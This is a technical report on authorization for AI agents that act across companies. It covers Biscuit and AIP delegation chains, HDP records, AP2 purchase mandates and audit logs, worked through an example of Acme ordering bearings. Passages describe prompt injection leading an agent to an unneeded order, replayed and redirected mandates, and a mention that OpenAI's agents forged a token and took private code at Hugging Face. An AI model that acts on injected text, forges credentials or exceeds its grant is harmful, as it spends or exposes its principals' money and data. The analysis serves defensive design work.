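### Macaroons and Biscuit tokens

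A macaroon, a token format from 2014, lets its holder add limits without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Acme and its agent could build a delivery grant like this:

```
code0 = HMAC(Acme's secret key, token ID)
code1 = HMAC(code0, "deliveries only")
code2 = HMAC(code1, "at most $400")
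```

Whoever adds a limit uses the current code as the key to compute the next code, then passes on the limits in plain text with only the newest code. B's agent receives `code2`, so it can add "at most $350", but it can't remove the $400 limit without `code1`. Acme checks the macaroon by recomputing every code from its secret key. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for teams of agents, uses macaroons this way to let a managing agent give a database agent a read-only version of its own access to project records.

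C can't check the macaroon without Acme's secret key. If C had that key, it could write itself a grant for $50,000, and an auditor couldn't tell whether Acme or C had made a given macaroon.

Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with key pairs. Acme signs the first block of the token with its private key. Each block includes the public key for checking the next one, so anybody who has Acme's public key can verify them all without being able to forge them. Blocks can contain rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Every rule in every block has to hold, so an extra rule can only reduce what the token allows. Biscuit is only a token format, so it doesn't define how C finds Acme's public key or how an agent attaches the token to a request.

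### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a paper from March, adds those missing parts to Biscuit. Prakash tightened the rules in August in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026), an individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Another individual's IETF draft has the same title but describes a different design.

In Prakash's protocol, an agent's name can be based on a web domain, as in `aip:web:acme.example/purchasing`. Acme publishes a signed file on its website with the public keys for that name. A short-lived agent can use its own public key as its name, which requires no website.

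For a single step between two parties, AIP uses a compact token that lists the permitted tools, a dollar budget and an expiry time. Longer chains use Biscuit blocks. The authority block sets the outer limits, and each delegation block records who delegates to whom, for what purpose and within what limits. An agent may add a completion block at the end to report the result and cost.

AIP's narrowing rule compares each delegation block with the block before it:

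- The list of tools may only stay the same or shrink.
- The list of permitted domains may only stay the same or shrink.
- The budget may not rise.
- The expiry time may not move later.

A block that leaves out a limit inherits the nearest earlier one. If the authority block names a principal, no later block may name a different one.

### Acme's chain, block by block

Suppose Acme's agent has ordered the bearings and gives B's agent $400 for delivery. C's price has risen to $450, so B's agent writes the new figure into its own block. In AIP's standard template, with amounts in cents, the chain would be:

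```
Block 0, signed with Acme's key
  identity("aip:web:acme.example/purchasing");
  principal("aip:web:acme.example/dana");
  right("supplier-b/order-parts");
  right("book-delivery");
  max_depth(2);
  budget_ceiling(500000);
  check if tool($t),
    ["supplier-b/order-parts", "book-delivery"].contains($t);
  check if time($t), $t <= 2026-10-09T17:00:00Z;

Block 1, from Acme's agent to B's agent
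  delegator("aip:web:acme.example/purchasing");
  delegate("aip:web:supplier-b.example/dispatch");
  context("Deliver the bearings ordered on Tuesday");
  budget_ceiling(40000);
  check if tool($t), ["book-delivery"].contains($t);
  check if time($t), $t <= 2026-10-09T17:00:00Z;

Block 2, from B's agent to C's agent
  delegator("aip:web:supplier-b.example/dispatch");
  delegate("aip:web:carrier-c.example/booking");
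  context("Van delivery to Acme's plant on Thursday");
  budget_ceiling(45000);
  check if tool($t), ["book-delivery"].contains($t);
  check if time($t), $t <= 2026-10-09T17:00:00Z;
```

The template has no field for a supplier, so Acme has put B's name in the ordering tool's name. Acme also has to know what C calls its booking tool, or allow any tool.

C must run seven checks in a fixed order. If block 2 had kept to $400, they would go as follows:

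1. **Signatures.** C verifies every block in turn, starting from Acme's public key.
2. **Root key.** C fetches the file for `aip:web:acme.example/purchasing` from Acme's website and confirms that it lists the same key.
3. **Depth.** The chain has two delegation blocks, and Acme allowed two.
4. **Narrowing.** The tools, budgets and expiry times never widen, since $400 is no more than $400, which is less than $5,000. Dana is still the principal.
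5. **Purpose.** Both delegation blocks contain a non-empty description.
6. **This request.** C's agent wants to book a delivery on Thursday. That tool is on every list, and Friday's deadline hasn't passed.
7. **Withdrawn keys.** If Acme's file gives an address for cancellations, C checks that nobody has revoked a key in the chain.

With $450 in block 2, the first three checks still pass. The signatures are genuine because B's agent did write and sign the block. The fourth check fails because $450 is more than the $400 in block 1, even though it is well below Acme's $5,000. C then returns the error `aip_budget_exceeded`. To pay the new price, B's agent has to ask Acme's agent for a larger grant.

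Prakash claimed in a March paper that Biscuit's own rules would block any attempt to widen a grant. The August draft corrects this. Biscuit's signatures prove that successive key holders added the blocks in order, but a recipient who checked only the signatures would accept the $450.

The fourth check compares budgets only with one another, not with the price of the job. If the budget in block 2 were $400 and C charged $450, all seven checks would pass. Prakash leaves spending to the platform that runs the agents. In practice, B and C would each have to compare their own price with the budget ceiling, which is easy once they have verified the ceiling.

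The seven checks also establish less about the agents' identities than Prakash claims in the draft, which lists the identity of every delegator and delegate among the things a valid chain establishes. Only the second check compares a key with a published name, and only for block 0. No check requires the delegator in block 2 to be the delegate in block 1. C can be sure which key started the chain, but it has less reason to trust the later names.

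### Sending a chain through MCP and A2A

When Acme's agent calls a tool at B through the Model Context Protocol, it puts the token in an extra HTTP header. If the token is larger than 4 KB, the header can contain a link to it instead. B's server runs the seven checks and passes the verified identity to the ordering tool. If a check fails, the server returns one of nine error codes, which distinguish problems with the token from requests that exceed the token's limits.

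Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents send tasks to one another. Each agent describes itself on an "agent card", but the protocol doesn't prove that the description is true. AIP adds the agent's AIP name to the card and puts the token in the task's metadata. The sender adds a delegation block before sending the task, and the receiving agent checks that this last block names it. C's agent would therefore reject a chain in which B had named another carrier.

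C would need new software to use any of this. *InterSAGE* (2026), a competing proposal, points out that every recipient of a chained AIP token has to run a Datalog engine.

### Measured costs and attack tests

Prakash measured the March version on a single Apple computer, with one implementation in Python and another in Rust. A chain with two delegation blocks, like Acme's, was 1,172 bytes and took 0.25 milliseconds to verify in Python, and was 1,316 bytes and took 0.40 milliseconds in Rust. Over a local HTTP connection, a chained token added 0.18 milliseconds to a tool call that otherwise took 0.30. In ten runs with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2.75 seconds.

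Speed is therefore unlikely to be a reason to reject AIP. But the tests did not run over the internet, where C would sometimes have to fetch Acme's file, and Prakash did not compare AIP with OAuth. C may keep a copy of the file for at most five minutes, so it can verify chains "offline" only for that long.

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each. Requests without signatures had no protection against any of them. The table compares AIP with an ordinary signed JSON Web Token, a format many OAuth systems use.

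| Attack | What the test did | Rejected by AIP | Rejected with an ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Called an email tool with permission only to search | 100 | 100 |
| Too many hand-offs | Delegated twice when the limit was one | 100 | 0 |
| Expired token | Presented a token 60 seconds after it expired | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong key | Checked a token against an unrelated public key | 100 | 100 |
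| Blank purpose | Delegated without a description | 100 | 0 |
| Altered token | Changed a character in the token | 100 | 100 |

Repeating each attack 100 times adds little because the software should respond the same way each time, so the results are closer to six tests than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens missed two attacks because they have no field for delegation depth or purpose. An agent could satisfy AIP's own purpose field simply by writing "task".

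In a separate set of 100 tests, both implementations rejected every attempt to add tools, raise a budget or extend an expiry time. Prakash has since replaced the budget rule because the old one could not make the intended comparison, so these tests are weak evidence for the current budget rule.

### A record that grants no permission

Asiri Dalugoda of the company Helixar proposed another signed chain, the Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) protocol, in March 2026. In the original version, described in *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), agents checked the chain before they acted. The October 6 version, described in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), forbids this. HDP records are now meant only for auditors, and a service may no longer grant or refuse a request because of one. Dalugoda argues that a second permission check, alongside the service's own, would give attackers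 another target.

For Acme, the record would start with Dana's request, ideally in her own words. Each agent that passed on the task would add a line about how it understood the job. Suppose Dana asked for delivery by Friday, and B's agent wrote "same-day courier", which no one had requested. If the courier cost less than $400, an AIP chain would pass every check, but an auditor could compare the HDP entries and see where the request had changed.

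Acme's system, as issuer, signs every entry in the record. B's agent would have to send its entry to Acme and wait for a signature, which would prove only that Acme had recorded the entry. Dalugoda concedes that this makes delegation between trust domains awkward and plans to let agents sign for themselves in a later version. B's agent could also delete C's entry from the end of the record, and the shortened record would still pass verification. C could expose the deletion if it had kept its own copy.

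Dalugoda also objects to limits on how many times agents may delegate a permission, because an agent can always share its credential and a limit only hides the hand-off. This weakens AIP's result on excessive hand-offs, since the test covered only an agent that openly added a second block. The agent could have given its token to somebody else without adding a block.

| Question | AIP chain, as C checks it | HDP record, as an auditor reads it |
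|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | The chain names each agent, but C confirms only the key behind block 0 | Names that Acme's system recorded |
| For whom does it act? | Dana, if block 0 names her | Dana |
| What permission did it receive, and may it pass it on? | Tools, budget, expiry and number of hand-offs | Dana's request, as a record only |
| Does this exact request fall within it? | C can check the tool and time, and must compare the price itself | The auditor can judge afterwards |
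| Is the permission still in force? | C can check for withdrawn keys, but not for a single cancelled grant | The record doesn't show this |
| Could a third party establish this later? | Yes, with the saved token and Acme's public key, except for who presented the token | Yes for what Acme recorded, but not whether the record is complete |

### Who may sign for Acme

All seven AIP checks depend on a key published at `acme.example`. They don't show that the key's holder is authorized to spend Acme's money, since someone on Acme's web team might be able to publish a key there. If the signer's name is itself a public key, C learns even less, because anybody can generate one.

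Acme has the same problem internally. Suppose Dana may approve purchases only up to $2,000. A block that named her as principal and set a $5,000 ceiling would still pass, because AIP carries no information about her permissions. Prakash acknowledges this gap when comparing AIP with nine requirements from Reece's draft. AIP fails two of them, the check on the principal's permissions and proof of possession. Prakash counts verification between companies as met because C can fetch Acme's key without a prior arrangement. But Reece distinguished getting a key from connecting it to a real business, and AIP does only the first.

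Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, expresses the whole decision as one function:

```
Verify(credentials, proof of control, delegation chain, policy, current status)
  → true or false
```

The delegation chain has to end at a trusted root, but the recipient sets the list of trusted roots as part of its policy. C therefore still needs an independent reason to put Acme's key on its list.

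A decentralized identifier (DID) doesn't give outsiders a reason to trust its owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a DID as an identifier that its owner creates from a public key and that leads to a document with the owner's keys. A company can prove that it controls a DID without a central registry, but so can a fraudster. Prakash calls this way of establishing trust circular and objects that most types of DID depend on a blockchain. The first criticism is sound, but the second is weaker, since some DIDs use ordinary web domains and Saavedra Martinez treats blockchains as optional.

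A verifiable credential, a set of claims that an issuer signs about somebody else, can fill the gap. A chamber of commerce might sign a claim that a particular key belongs to Acme, and Acme's agent could send the credential with the chain. C would then have to trust the chamber, which is easier than investigating each of its members.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) offers a root of trust for companies in many countries. It oversees the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. The verifiable version, the vLEI, is a signed credential. GLEIF authorises issuers, who check a company before giving it a credential. The company can then authorise credentials for people who act for it, with their roles. C could follow the signatures from Dana's credential to Acme's, then to the issuer and finally to GLEIF, and would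 need to trust only GLEIF's key at the start.

If Dana signed block 0 with the key in her credential, C would know that a person with a stated role at the real Acme had made the grant. C might not know whether a purchasing manager there may spend $5,000, but it could argue much more strongly that it reasonably believed so. Many companies get the identifier because financial rules require it, so a small manufacturer may not have one. AIP also doesn't define a place for a vLEI. The published file can name an outside credential that supports the signing key, but Prakash's example is a SPIFFE identity for a running program.

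### Cancellation, spending and theft

A chain that C can check without calling Acme is harder to cancel, as Reece acknowledged. AIP relies mainly on short lifetimes and recommends less than an hour for compact tokens. If Acme followed that advice for the bearings, its servers would have to keep issuing new tokens until Friday, so C would depend on those servers again. Acme could also remove the signing key from its published file, but that would cancel every grant made with the key, including those for office supplies. Prakash has postponed cancellation of individual tokens to a later version.

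In the last of the seven checks, C applies the maximum age that Reece proposed for saved data. With a one-hour limit, a key that Acme withdrew at 10:00 could work until almost 11:00, but with a one-minute limit, a short outage of Acme's server would stop the delivery.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that combines both approaches. A recipient can by itself verify a token's signed terms, but a gateway with current records checks for cancellations and the remaining budget. This suits a single company, but Acme, B and C would first have to agree on who runs the gateway.

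*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes VERA, a system that cancels one link in a network of delegations. An agent keeps its access if someone else has independently authorised it. C's agent could then lose Acme's job but keep another customer's, if all the companies shared up-to-date records of the network.

Narrowing limits the size of each grant but not their total. B's agent could use its $400 grant to book two carriers at the same moment, each with a valid chain, and Acme might owe $800. In general, an agent holding a grant of *b* dollars can make *n* further grants of up to *b* each, for a total of up to *n* × *b*. Acme's agent could avoid this by dividing its budget, for example by giving $3,000 to each of two suppliers only if it had $6,000 to spend, but some of the money would sit idle when a supplier needed less than its share. A shared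 counter would avoid the waste, but somebody has to run it, and every supplier has to consult it. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, which tracks a session's budget, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one request at a time.

A thief who copies C's token can use it, because AIP tokens are bearer tokens. Narrowing reduces the harm, since the token allows only deliveries of up to $400 each until Friday. The tokens stolen from Drift gave access to whole customer databases. Prakash leaves proof of possession to other standards, such as signed HTTP requests. The proposal for crypto-bound tokens has the agent sign a random string from the service, but a thief who has also stolen the agent's private key would pass this check.

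Theft of Acme's own signing key would be far worse, because the thief could sign new grants for any amount, and they would pass every check until Acme noticed and withdrew the key. OpenAI's agents did something similar at Hugging Face when they forged a token with genuine signing material.

These checks don't stop an agent from misusing its authority within its limits. Suppose hidden text on a supplier's web page tricks Acme's agent into ordering $3,200 of bearings that Acme doesn't need. The order passes because the tool, price and date are all allowed and the signatures are genuine. Prakash places such misuse outside the protocol. An HDP record might help an auditor notice it later, if the agent described its action accurately. Acme can reduce the risk with a narrower grant, such as one for a single order of a stated part, quantity and price. Payment companies have begun to build signed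 purchase mandates on that principle.

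## Signed purchase mandates in agent payments

A purchase mandate is a signed record of what a buyer has allowed an agent to buy. The shop and the payment companies can check it for themselves. The main example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026 and still current in late August, lets an agent complete a purchase after its user has logged off.

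Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the transfer would keep the protocol independent of any one platform. FIDO has two working groups on agents. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on how users delegate actions to agents. The payments group planned to review AP2 and develop it further, so AP2 is a starting draft, not yet a FIDO standard.

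### Two mandates tied to one order

AP2 uses two mandates because a shop and a payment company need to know different things. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the credential provider (a wallet or similar service that holds the buyer's payment details), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. B therefore doesn't need Acme's card number, and the card company doesn't need to know that Acme buys bearings.

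A hash, or digest, ties the two together. B writes out the final order, with items, prices and delivery, and signs it. Both mandates then include the hash of that signed order, under two different names:

```
checkout_hash  = hash(B's signed order)    in the checkout mandate
transaction_id = hash(B's signed order)    in the payment mandate
```

If somebody attaches the payment mandate to a different order, the hashes don't match and the payment should fail.

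An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate authorises a single exact purchase. If Dana is at her desk when the order is ready, she can approve the closed mandates herself. Acme's instruction on Monday requires the agent to act later without her, so she approves open mandates, and the agent closes them when it finds a purchase within the limits.

### Acme's order from Monday to Tuesday

1. On Monday, the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from Dana's instruction.
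2. A separate screen shows her both drafts. AP2 calls this screen a trusted surface and requires ordinary code to run it, not a language model. Dana approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
3. On Tuesday, the agent puts together an order at B. B signs it, with $3,200 for the bearings and $400 for delivery.
4. The agent writes the hash of B's signed order into two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The open mandates contain the matching public key, so a thief who copied them could not close them.
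5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and limits and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to B. B checks that the hash matches the order it signed, and that the order fits Dana's limits.
7. B's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
8. B signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt includes the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

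In simplified form, Dana's open payment mandate would look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 500000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier-b", "name": "Supplier B" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open checkout mandate)" }
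  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(public key of Acme's agent)" },
  "exp": 1791565200
}
```

The maximum is in cents, and the last field is Friday's deadline. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the amount field as whole cents, but the example beside that description uses 100.50. Software that followed the description would read a limit of 5000 as $50.

Acme's limit to "parts" is harder to express. AP2's item field takes a list of product codes and quantities, so Dana would have to know on Monday exactly which bearings she wanted. She could omit the list, but then an order for office chairs from B would pass too.

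The maximum applies to each payment separately, so AP2 also has a budget limit. This limit requires the verifier to add up all earlier payments under the same mandate. A credential provider can do that even if Acme allows two suppliers, because payments to both go through it. If Acme paid through two providers, neither would see the total.

Carrier C gets no mandate from Acme. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. But Acme pays B for the delivery, and B can then book C as its own purchase. C still can't check that Acme agreed to the hand-off, although this matters less to C if B's payment goes through.

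### Who vouches for Dana

AP2 allows two ways to sign an open mandate, and they differ in whom B has to trust. In one, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives Dana a credential in advance, and she uses it to approve the mandate. B trusts the issuer and doesn't need to know who runs the agent. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows Dana the mandate on its own screen and signs it with its own key, so B relies on that company's statement that she agreed. The statement is more precise than a sandbox log and easier to check, but the same company still controls both the agent and the evidence.

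| Question | What AP2 gives B |
|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | A key for the agent. AP2 leaves identifying the agent to other protocols |
| For whom does it act? | Dana, on the word of her credential's issuer or of the platform |
| What permission did it receive, and may it pass it on? | Merchant, items, amount and expiry, as far as AP2 has fields for them. It has no rules for passing permission on |
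| Does this exact request fall within it? | B checks the goods, and the credential provider checks the payment |
| Is the permission still in force? | Until the mandate expires. The agent's own app should let Dana manage active mandates |
| Could a third party establish this later? | Yes, if somebody kept the mandates and receipts, but AP2 sets no rules for keeping them |

As with AIP chains, neither way of signing shows how much of Acme's money Dana may spend. ChainIT, an identity and payments company, sells a remedy. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose in *Provable Authority* that each company keep a versioned record of who may act for it, in what role and up to what amount. Any grant to an agent refers to that record. Before a payment, the system computes a digest of the exact transaction, checks it against the current record and sets aside the money, so that two simultaneous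 orders can't use the same budget. It then issues a single-use credential valid only for that transaction.

The system would catch a mandate that exceeded Dana's own approval limit. But all five authors are ChainIT executives, and the paper describes the company's own architecture. B would have to trust ChainIT's record of Acme, and the single-use credential offers protection only if the payment system enforces it.

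### Replayed and redirected mandates

A genuine mandate can cause harm if it is used twice. Agents are more likely than people to reuse one, because they retry automatically when a connection fails and often run several tasks at once. If Acme's agent loses its connection after sending the order and sends it again, B might ship the order twice.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied attacks on mandates at eBay, using simulated agents and a mock shop. Their baseline verifier checked a mandate's signature and expiry date, which they took to be what AP2 required. They attacked it by resending a valid mandate to the same shop, reusing one in a different task or at a different shop, and redirecting a leaked one to an action its user hadn't authorised. The baseline stopped none of the attacks.

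Their own verifier adds two checks. For the first, the signed mandate includes a hash of its intended context:

```
context hash = SHA-256(task ID + agent ID + merchant ID + scope)
```

The verifier recomputes the mandate's context hash from the incoming request and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. Each mandate also includes a one-time number, which the verifier stores on first use and refuses after that. Lan and colleagues found that the two checks together stopped every attack they tested and raised no false alarms. Used alone, the one-time number stopped only repeats at the same shop, and the context hash stopped only reuse elsewhere. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it spent on checking the signature.

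The scores of 0% and 100% follow from the design, since a verifier that keeps no record of past mandates has to accept a second copy. The experiment shows that the two checks do different jobs and add little overhead, but it can't show how often real payment systems would fail. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lan's group examined version 0.1 of AP2, and that version 0.2 added defences against replay. In version 0.2, a payment mandate names the payee and includes the hash of one order, so most redirection should fail if every verifier follows the rules.

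Repeated use is less settled. B can refuse to complete the same signed order twice, but a second order under the same open mandate is harder to catch. AP2 forbids the agent to make one until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but it only says that credential providers, networks and processors "may" refuse overlapping mandates. The agent's operator can enforce the rule with ordinary code that guards the signing key, but B would then be relying on controls inside another platform that it can't inspect.

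The mandates also can't protect against anything that happens before signing. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high in at least one kind of setup. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that a valid signature doesn't show a purchase reflects the user's wishes if somebody manipulated the information the agent used. AP2's designers accept this. They assume nobody can prevent prompt injection, the use of hostile text to redirect an agent, and rely on Dana's limits to cap the loss.

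*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) checks whether steps that a protocol allows individually can combine into a violation. It lists 40 previously undocumented issues in four protocols, 10 of them in AP2. These are faults in specifications and models, and the paper doesn't present them as proven weaknesses in live systems.

### What the other payment protocols prove

Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI have each backed a protocol that covers a different part of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, relies on signed web requests and Web Bot Auth, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison. A signed request identifies the agent but not what the customer wants. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same criticism of the identity tools now appearing for agents across the web, since a service can learn from them who is asking but not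 whether to grant the request.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe announced in September 2025, connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and a Stripe payment token. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, launched with Google, is closest to AP2. Verifiable Intent creates a tamper-resistant record that links a person's identity, their instructions and the agent's action, and shows each party only the part it needs. Mastercard has mentioned business purchasing as a use, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Mastercard has contributed the framework to FIDO's payments group.

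| Protocol | Published by | What it mainly proves | What B would learn about Acme's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Who the agent is | Whose key signed the request |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Only how to pay | That it can collect the money |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | What the buyer permitted | What Dana approved, and on what conditions |

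B could use several of these together, but it would then have to support several systems. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working to make agent payment protocols compatible, as McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify developed for agent shopping, *AP2 Mandates* describes AP2 as an extension that takes effect only if the business and the agent's platform both support it.

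### Why payments have gone further

Card networks had already solved much of the problem of trust between strangers. B accepts a card from a buyer it has never met because both companies' banks follow the same network's rules. A payment mandate can use the same arrangement, whereas the OAuth methods required B to register each customer's issuer first.

Payments also consist of a few exact facts, mainly who pays whom, how much, when and for which order. Software can compare $3,600 with $5,000 without interpreting anything. The possible income is also an incentive to develop mandates. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, cites estimates that agents could arrange $3 trillion to $5 trillion of purchases a year by 2030. He adds that it is still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how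 anyone would confirm it.

Established liability rules are another advantage, though they don't fit agents well. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a FIDO conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the panel noted that the law on delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Rinearson welcomed the new protocols but thinks lasting trust will need regulation.

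AP2 supplies evidence for these rules but leaves the decision to others. If Acme denied ordering the bearings, the card network could compare Dana's signed mandate with the order. If the agent had bought the wrong bearings within her limits, the same evidence would count against Acme. Acme might not recover the money from the agent's supplier either. todaq's essay *Settlement Without Proof* cites an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, which found that standard disclaimers typically leave the customer liable when an agent wrongly authorises a payment. The essay's publisher sells technology for proving what agents did, but the finding about contracts comes from the law firm. The essay also describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted on its own.

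B and Acme might still disagree about which terms of sale applied. To address this, the American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger have introduced the Legal Context Protocol. It lets agents find and verify the legal terms, each side's consent and the process for settling disputes, according to Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Google and IBM are among its backers. A mandate shows that Dana allowed a purchase from B, and the protocol would also show whether she could return the bearings and who would hear a complaint.

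### Tasks that are not purchases

AP2's method of authorisation could work outside payments. Its documentation lets others define new kinds of mandate and new limits, and a verifier must refuse any limit it doesn't recognise. The method would suit delivery bookings well. C could sign a booking with the address, weight, date and price, and B's agent could present a mandate that allowed bookings of that kind. The telemedicine portal discussed at the start could likewise check a mandate that allowed an agent to read only text records from the past year.

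The method works less well when nobody can describe the permitted action in advance. Suppose Dana asks her agent to settle a complaint with B by email. She can set a minimum refund, but no simple rule would let B check whether the agent may also accept a credit note or promise future orders. She could approve the final wording herself, as she would approve a closed mandate, but then the agent would have to wait for her.

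Proof, an identity company, has built a protocol called x401 for approvals like this. When a website asks for proof, the agent shows the user the proposed action, and the user approves it with a biometric check. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, a hardware-protected key then signs evidence linking the person's verified identity to the approved terms, and the website can verify that evidence itself. Proof intends to submit x401 to FIDO's group on delegating actions to agents. For Acme's complaint, B would know that Dana had accepted these exact terms. However, B would have to support x401, and someone with dozens of agents would soon be approving requests without reading them.

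Outside payments, the institutions behind mandates are harder to copy than the mandates themselves. No credential provider counts how many patient records an agent has read, and no card network decides who is liable when one leaks. A bank can return Acme's $3,600, but Hugging Face could not take back the private code that OpenAI's agents had downloaded.

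## Linking audit records across organisations

Grants, signed chains and mandates help B and C decide whether to honour a request, but they don't record what happened next. If Acme refuses to pay for a delivery, an auditor has to find out what Dana asked for, what each agent passed on and what C did, and each company has only part of that information.

Acme's platform might log that the purchasing agent called B's ordering tool at 14:05 on Tuesday. That entry is only the platform's own account, doesn't identify the grant the agent was using, and contains nothing that matches an entry in B's log. To be useful to another company, an audit record needs a signature that shows who wrote it, some proof of when it existed, and an identifier that also appears in the other companies' records.

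### Four kinds of record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common system for audit records across organisations. It is an individual draft at the IETF, last revised on September 7, and its field names are placeholders. The records are intended for auditors working after the event, and real-time blocking is out of scope.

The draft describes four kinds of record:

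- **Interaction records** contain prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals.
- **Action records** describe what an agent did to an outside system, such as placing an order.
- **Delegation records** state who gave authority to whom, for what and within which limits.
- **Authorization transition records** note each change in permission, such as an approval, a narrower grant or a cancellation. Read in order, they show which permission was in force at any moment.

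Each company writes its own records, whereas in Dalugoda's HDP, Acme's system signs every entry. Each request carries an audit context so that an auditor can join the records later. The context includes an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the event that led to the current one, and a list of the people and agents involved so far. It could be sent in HTTP headers or inside an access token.

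When B's agent hands the delivery to C's agent, B's delegation record could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "acme-7731",
  "parent_id": "act-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:20:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "supplier-b-dispatch" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "carrier-c-booking" },
  "scope": ["deliveries.create"],
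  "constraints": {
    "max_usd": 400,
    "expires_at": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The `trace_id` is the same in every company's records of this job. The Acme example adds the spending limit, whereas the constraint in the draft's own sample is an expiry time.

### A disputed delivery

Suppose C delivers the bearings on Thursday by express van and charges $650. B adds the $650 to Acme's bill, and Acme refuses to pay more than the $400 it agreed to. An auditor collects every record marked `acme-7731`:

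1. Acme's interaction record from Monday, with Dana's instruction.
2. The delegation record for the hand-off from Acme's agent to B's agent.
3. B's action record of the $3,200 order.
4. B's delegation record for the hand-off to C's agent.
5. C's action record of the $650 booking.

The auditor then looks for the first record that allows or mentions $650.

| Where $650 first appears | Likely explanation |
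|---|---|
| Acme's delegation to B | Acme's agent went beyond Dana's instruction |
| B's delegation to C | B's agent raised the limit |
| C's booking | C's agent booked a dearer service than B had allowed |
| An authorization transition record showing Dana's approval | Acme agreed to the higher price |

Kühlewind and Birkholz give a similar example. A user asks for a cheap flight and receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket after three agents handle the request. The user wants a refund but can't tell whether the fault lies with their own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's.

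The company at fault also writes some of the evidence. B could have told C's agent that $650 was fine and then recorded $400. Kühlewind and Birkholz partly address this by having the receiving service record each request as it arrives, whatever the sending agent reports. The auditor would then see that C's records contradict B's, but might not be able to tell which company's are wrong.

The paper acknowledges that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. The architecture also depends on agents passing on the audit context, which the agents that reached Hugging Face had no reason to do.

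### Receipts from a log that nobody can rewrite

B could write its delegation record on Friday, after Acme complains, and date it Tuesday. A signature doesn't prevent this, because B would be signing its own record. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want companies to register important records with a transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anybody to change old ones. They rely on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF design for digital supply chains. Registration would work like this:

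1. B signs its record.
2. B sends the signed record to the log. It can leave out the contents and include only their hash.
3. The log's operator checks that its rules allow B to register the record, then adds it to the end.
4. The operator returns a receipt, a signed proof of the record's place in the log.
5. B keeps the receipt with the record and can show both to an auditor.

Logs of this kind commonly use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. A receipt contains only the hashes needed to compute the root from one entry, which is about log₂ *n* hashes for a log of *n* entries, or 20 for a million entries. If the operator changed an old entry, the root would no longer match earlier receipts.

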